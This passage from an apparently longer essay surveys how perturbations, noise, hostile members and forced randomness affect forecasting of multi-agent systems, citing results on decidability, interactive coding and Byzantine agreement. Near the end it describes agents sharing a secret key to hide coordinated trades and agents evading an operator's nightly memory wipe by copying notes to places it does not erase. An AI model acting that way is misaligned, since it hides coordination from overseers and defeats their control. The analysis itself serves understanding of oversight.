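As n grows, the adversary becomes weaker, and the perturbed machine behaves more like the original. A forecaster might therefore ask whether the adversary can succeed for every n. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find an n for which the adversary fails, if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends. Asarin and Bouajjani prove that no method can answer the question in every case.

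The proof starts with any machine M that either stops or uses more and more tape for ever. A second machine runs M's program but rejects if M stops, and accepts if it ever reads a special symbol, #, which M never writes. If M stops, it has used only a limited stretch of tape, and an adversary who can't reach that stretch can't interfere. If M runs for ever, the adversary can place a # on each side, just beyond distance n, and the head eventually reaches one, so the second machine accepts. The adversary therefore succeeds for every n exactly when M never stops, so deciding whether it does would solve the halting problem.

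A system is robust if arbitrarily small perturbations don't change its answers. For robust systems, the question is decidable, because a computer can run the undisturbed system, which eventually confirms every yes, while testing weaker and weaker adversaries, which eventually confirms every no. However, no algorithm can always tell whether an answer is robust. In the construction with #, the second machine never accepts without an adversary, so its answer is robust exactly when M stops.

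Asarin and Bouajjani prove similar results for several continuous systems, including one in which an adversary may push a moving point by up to ε at every step. One of the point's coordinates stays constant unless the adversary pushes it. The adversary needs about 1/ε steps to move that coordinate by 1 and reach the accepting region. If the machine hidden in the system stops, the run ends after a fixed number of steps, so an adversary with a small enough ε can't reach the region in time.

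### Robust systems can still be hard to predict

A decidable forecasting question can still take arbitrarily long to answer. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, therefore ask how large a perturbation a system can withstand. They call a system polynomially robust if there is a polynomial q such that, for questions of size n, perturbations of size 2^−q(n) don't change the answer. If such a system has suitably smooth and easily computed rules on a bounded space, the question of whether one point can reach another is in PSPACE, meaning it can be answered with an amount of memory polynomial in n.

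The algorithm divides the space into small cubes and looks for a path between them. In two dimensions, there are about a trillion cubes with sides of 2^−20. To check for a path of up to 2^40 steps, the algorithm tries each cube as the halfway point, then checks each half of the path the same way. It stores only about 40 halfway points of 40 bits each, or 1,600 bits, but it repeats an enormous amount of work.

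Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that this problem is also among the hardest in PSPACE. The proof encodes a machine with S tape cells in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3, so that different configurations stay at least 4^−(S+1) apart. Each head move multiplies any existing error on one side of the tape by four and divides any error on the other side by four. Because the head stays within S cells, these changes largely cancel, and the total error is at most about 4^S times the number of steps times the size of a push. Small enough pushes therefore never turn one configuration into another. If S has no limit, the gap between configurations shrinks towards zero, which is why PSPACE-hardness survives small pushes but undecidability doesn't.

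Blanc's proof uses pushes smaller than 2^−9S, where S is the number of cells, so for 100 cells they have to be below about 10^−271. No physical quantity is that precise. Digital agents avoid this problem by storing information in many separate bits, each of which can withstand a fairly large voltage error.

Blanc and Bournez also show that a robust system is safe from an unwanted state exactly when some region contains the starting point but not that state, and no push up to a certain size can make the system leave the region. For example, under the rule f(x) = x/2 with pushes of up to 0.1, a system anywhere between −1 and 1 moves to a point between −0.6 and 0.6, so it can never reach 2.

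Such regions can be useful even if the agents' behaviour is otherwise unpredictable. If a payment system rejects every transfer that would make an account's balance negative, and nobody can tamper with it, the balance stays at or above zero whatever the agents try. To predict this, a forecaster needs to understand the payment system but not the agents.

### Different definitions of robustness give different answers

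*Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000) seems to contradict these results. Henzinger and Raskin study systems that switch between modes while continuous quantities, such as temperatures, change at rates within given ranges. Earlier proofs of undecidability relied on a single, exactly timed run. Henzinger and Raskin replace it with a bundle of runs that have the same events in the same order at slightly different times. They show that it is still undecidable whether such a bundle can reach a given mode.

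The results don't conflict, because they use different definitions. Henzinger and Raskin allow a different tolerance for each run, so a longer computation can use a smaller one. They point out that a fixed precision often does make such problems decidable. Their definition also requires a margin for the answer yes, because nearby runs must reach the mode too. Decidability for robust systems depends instead on a margin for the answer no, so that small pushes at every step can't add up and reach a state that the undisturbed system avoids.

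Whether the noise has a fixed strength or a vanishing one also matters when the noise is random. In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Collins (2005) let each tape cell change independently with probability ε at every step. For a fixed ε, an algorithm can compute the probability that the machine accepts an input. It first takes every state from which the machine could never stop and replaces it with a rejecting state. Noise then eventually ends every run, though this may take extremely long. For a machine with ten states, four symbols and ε = 10^−6, the proof guarantees only about a 10^−66 chance of stopping in every ten steps.

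As ε approaches zero, however, the limiting probability of acceptance can encode the halting problem, because the machine can use noise as a clock. A head moves along a blank tape until it finds a cell that noise has changed. After t steps it has passed t cells, which have been exposed to noise for t/2 steps on average, so it stops after roughly 1/√ε steps, or about 1,000 for ε = 10^−6 and a million for ε = 10^−12. Meanwhile, the machine runs a program on three copies of a tape with majority voting. It accepts if the program stops before the head does and rejects otherwise. Less noise gives the program more time, so the probability of acceptance approaches 1 if the program ever stops and 0 if it doesn't.

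| Source | Disturbance | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asarin and Bouajjani | An adversary rewrites cells more than n places away | Can the adversary succeed for one given n? | Decidable |
| Asarin and Bouajjani | The same | Can the adversary succeed for every n? | Undecidable, except in robust systems |
| Blanc | Pushes too small to change the answer | Can the system reach a target? | PSPACE-complete |
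| Henzinger and Raskin | Small changes in timing, with a separate tolerance for each run | Can a bundle of runs reach a target? | Undecidable |
| Asarin and Collins | Each cell changes with probability ε | How likely is acceptance at a given ε? | Computable |
| Asarin and Collins | The same | What is the limit as ε approaches zero? | Not computable in general |

*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) notes that there is no consensus on what realistic noise is. For AI agents, results about perturbations of a fixed strength are usually more relevant, because real attackers have particular abilities. The agents' finite storage already makes most such questions decidable, so what matters is how much computation it takes to answer them.

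### Limited attacks leave the computation intact

Many attackers can disturb only part of what a system does. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) constructs a universal machine that can carry out arbitrarily long computations even when some of its steps are faulty. The only restriction is that, for any k chosen steps, the probability that all of them are faulty is at most ε^k, for a small enough constant ε. If ε were 0.01, the probability that three chosen steps are all faulty would be at most one in a million. Within that limit, faults can depend on one another, and a burst of them can leave the head in the middle of a long stretch of maliciously rewritten tape. In Asarin and Collins's model, by contrast, noise also damages cells that the head isn't visiting and therefore can't repair.

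A conversation between agents is harder to protect than a stored text. Suppose two agents negotiate in 1,000 short messages, and an attacker can alter 1 per cent of what they send. If they send every message three times and take a majority vote, the attacker can alter 30 of the 3,000 copies. Altering two of a message's three copies changes the result of the vote, so the attacker can change 15 messages. Changing one early message may be enough to disrupt the negotiation, since every later reply depends on it. The agents can't encode the whole conversation in advance, because neither knows what to say next until the other has replied.

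In the 1990s, Leonard Schulman solved this problem and founded the field of interactive coding. In his scheme, each symbol depends on everything the sender has sent so far. If two possible histories diverge, their encodings differ in a large share of the symbols from then on, so an attacker who causes a misunderstanding has to keep corrupting many later symbols to hide it. When the attacker's budget runs out, the agents discover the mismatch, go back to where the histories diverged and continue from there. The scheme lengthens the conversation by only a constant factor, whatever its original length.

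Schulman's scheme could withstand the corruption of one symbol in 240. In 2011, Mark Braverman and Anup Rao raised the limit to any share below a quarter, provided that the symbols come from a large enough alphabet. No scheme with a fixed speaking order can do better, because one of the two agents sends at most half of the symbols, and an attacker can make that agent's message ambiguous by corrupting half of those, which is at most a quarter of the total. If the attacker replaces the first half of message A with the first half of message B, the receiver can't tell whether the sender meant A or meant B and had its second half corrupted.

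Any computation that two agents can carry out over a clean channel can therefore survive such an attack, so the corruption does not help a forecaster. This holds only if both agents follow the scheme. Ordinary network software uses a simpler defence, a cryptographic check that lets the receiver detect an altered message and ask for it again. An attacker without the key can then block messages but not forge them.

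### Hostile members of a group

An agent may itself be faulty or hostile. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied Byzantine agreement, in which the honest members of a group must reach the same decision while other members send whatever messages they like. If the honest members all start with the same proposal, they must adopt it. Without digital signatures, a method can guarantee this only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

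Three members are too few to coordinate reliably if one of them is dishonest. Suppose A has to tell B and C whether to buy or sell. B receives "buy" from A, but C reports that A said "sell". Either A gave different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. B has to buy in case A is honest. But if C is honest and did receive "sell", C has to sell for the same reason, so a dishonest A has made the two honest members act differently.

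With a fourth member, D, each receiver can compare A's order with two reports from the others and follow the majority. If A is honest, at least two of the three messages are right. If A is the traitor, the three honest receivers all get the same set of messages and reach the same decision. In general, 10 members can tolerate 3 traitors, and 100 can tolerate 33. Signatures prevent C from inventing an order from A, and an honest majority is then enough if messages arrive within a known time.

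In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that when messages can be delayed without limit, no deterministic method can guarantee a decision if even one member might crash. Michael Ben-Or had already found a way around this in 1983 by having undecided members toss coins. An adversary who controls the delays can't predict the tosses well enough to prevent agreement forever, so the members eventually agree with probability 1. The randomness makes the group more reliable without making it forget.

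Below these limits, the honest members can act together as one reliable computer and preserve even a very hard computation. But the limits apply to the number of faulty members, however they became faulty. If 100 agents run the same model, a deceptive message that fools one may fool them all, raising the number of faulty members from 0 to 100 at once.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of language models with a faulty member on tasks such as programming, mathematics and translation. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another's work, or adding an inspector, recovered much of the lost performance. The faulty agents introduced errors but did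 not adapt to the group's defences, so an attacker who did adapt could do more harm.

### Agents that randomise on purpose

An agent may act randomly because predictable behaviour is easy to exploit. Suppose a security agent can guard one of two accounts each night. One holds $3 million, the other holds $1 million, and a thief empties whichever he attacks if it is unguarded. If the agent always guards the larger account, the thief can take $1 million every night. If it guards the larger account with probability p, he gains on average $3(1 − p) million from attacking that account and $p million from attacking the other. The agent minimises the thief's best average gain by making these equal, which happens when p is three quarters and limits him to $750,000 a night.

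Nobody can predict which account the agent will guard tonight, but the payoffs alone determine the long-run share of three quarters. Efficient methods can find such probabilities in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, unlike in the noisy games whose equilibria remain hard to compute. But the agent's files are unaffected, and its other uses of them are as hard to predict as before.

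Traders can use strategic perturbations to mislead others. Someone who wants to sell a share might first place large buy orders, sell when the price rises, and then cancel the orders. The United States has banned this practice, known as spoofing, since 2010. If other traders responded as in the market where each share ordered raised the price by half a cent, false orders for 400 shares would raise the price by $2. Unlike noise traders' orders, these don't average out, because the trader always chooses the side that suits her. She may also change tactics once others learn to ignore her false orders, so averages from past trading may no longer describe the market.

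An agent can appear random without using any randomness. A keyed pseudo-random function takes a secret key and an input, such as the date, and returns bits that look like coin tosses. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, nobody without the key can distinguish these bits from real coin tosses in a practical amount of time. Suppose an agent buys when the first bit is 1 and sells when it is 0. Anyone with the key can list its purchases for the next ten years, but an outsider can only forecast that it will buy on about half of all days.

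A group with a shared key can also hide a coordinated action. For example, 100 agents might normally trade separately but all sell on any day when the first 12 bits are 0, which happens about once every 4,096 days, or 11 years. Someone who watches them for a year has about a 91 per cent chance of never seeing it, and seeing it once doesn't help to predict the next time. Like any shared disturbance, the key also erases very little information about the agents' past. If someone who has the key could reconstruct that past, the key erases at most its own 256 bits.

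### Adversaries who cannot avoid randomness

The do-nothing argument requires an adversary who can leave the system undisturbed. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an adversary who has to randomise. At each step, the adversary chooses a probability distribution that isn't too concentrated, and the input is drawn at random from it. An oblivious adversary fixes all the distributions in advance, while an adaptive one can choose each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the algorithm's responses.

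Suppose a program is learning the highest price a customer will pay, which is between 0 and 1. For each offer, it predicts whether the customer will accept. An adversary controls both the offers and the customer's responses. Unless it is forced to act with some randomness, the adversary can always offer a price in the middle of the range that could still contain the customer's maximum, then have the customer do the opposite of what the program predicted. Each mistake halves the range but always leaves some possible prices, so the program can keep making mistakes forever.

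Now suppose that the adversary must draw each offer from a distribution whose density is at most ten times the uniform density. If the program always bets that the limit lies in the larger part of the remaining range, every mistake still at least halves that range. After 20 mistakes, the range is less than a millionth of its original width, and each new offer has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling inside it. Further mistakes are therefore rare, even though the adversary sees everything the program does.

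The general proof compares the adversary's inputs with uniform random points. For each input, the proof draws 200 such points and accepts each with a probability equal to a tenth of the adversary's density at that point. The first accepted point has the distribution that the adversary chose. Each point has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance on average, so all 200 are rejected with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^−10. Over a million steps, the chance that all the adversary's inputs are among 200 million independent uniform points is therefore more than 99.9 per cent. As a result, many guarantees for independent data also hold against an adaptive adversary, in a modestly weaker form.

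Forced randomness doesn't always help this much. *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Graph Algorithms* (2025) reports that an adversary's adaptivity makes no difference in a handful of learning problems, but that an adaptive adversary can make information spread polynomially more slowly through a changing network than an oblivious one can. An exchange could force randomness on traders by adding a random delay to every order. This would stop hostile traders from timing their orders exactly, but it wouldn't affect what they remember or compute.

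### Making agents forget on purpose

An operator might try to make the system more predictable by injecting noise that does erase memory. The do-nothing argument wouldn't apply, because the agents couldn't avoid the noise. A complete table of the system's states would be practical only if the noise cut the agents' memory, as Braverman and colleagues define it, to about 20 bits.

Flipping bits is a very inefficient way to get there. If noise flips each stored bit independently with probability p at every step, a bit can carry 1 − h(p) bits of information to the next step, where h is the entropy formula for a yes-or-no event. For one gigabyte of storage, this gives:

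| Flip probability per step | Memory left |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 billion bits |
| 0.4 | 250 million bits |
| 0.49 | 2.5 million bits |
| 0.49997 | 22 bits |

With good error correction, agents could use nearly all the memory that remains, so the operator would have to make the storage almost completely random before a full table became practical. By then the agents would be almost useless, because 20 bits hold little more than one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, which can take 15.6 bits.

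The type of noise matters as well as its strength. Gaussian noise can occasionally push a system's state a long way, and analog systems with a bounded state space then lose information about how an input began. Bournez and Campagnolo report that these systems can recognize only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols under Gaussian noise, but can recognize every regular language when the noise is bounded and weak enough.

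Scheduled deletion is simpler than noise and works like the shared wipe. Suppose the operator erases all the agents' contexts and files every night and starts them from the same state each morning. If outside conditions are similar from day to day, the forecaster needs to simulate only single days. The agents keep their full memory during the day, so they can still do useful work. But they can't learn from earlier days or finish a task that takes longer than a day. The operator can restore standing rules every morning, but not facts that only the agents had discovered.

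Restarts can also remove the influence of early accidents. In the earlier example, two agents choosing a data format settled on A with probability 2/3 and never changed format afterwards. If the operator returned them to their original choices at random times, about once in 1,000 steps, they would use A roughly two thirds of the time in the long run, whichever format they settled on first. But each restart would also break an arrangement that was working.

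Agents that benefit from remembering may evade deletion by copying their notes to places the operator doesn't erase, such as a customer's inbox or a public web page. Deletion therefore works only if the operator controls every place the agents can write. An operator with that much control doesn't need to add noise, because it can limit how much the agents store.
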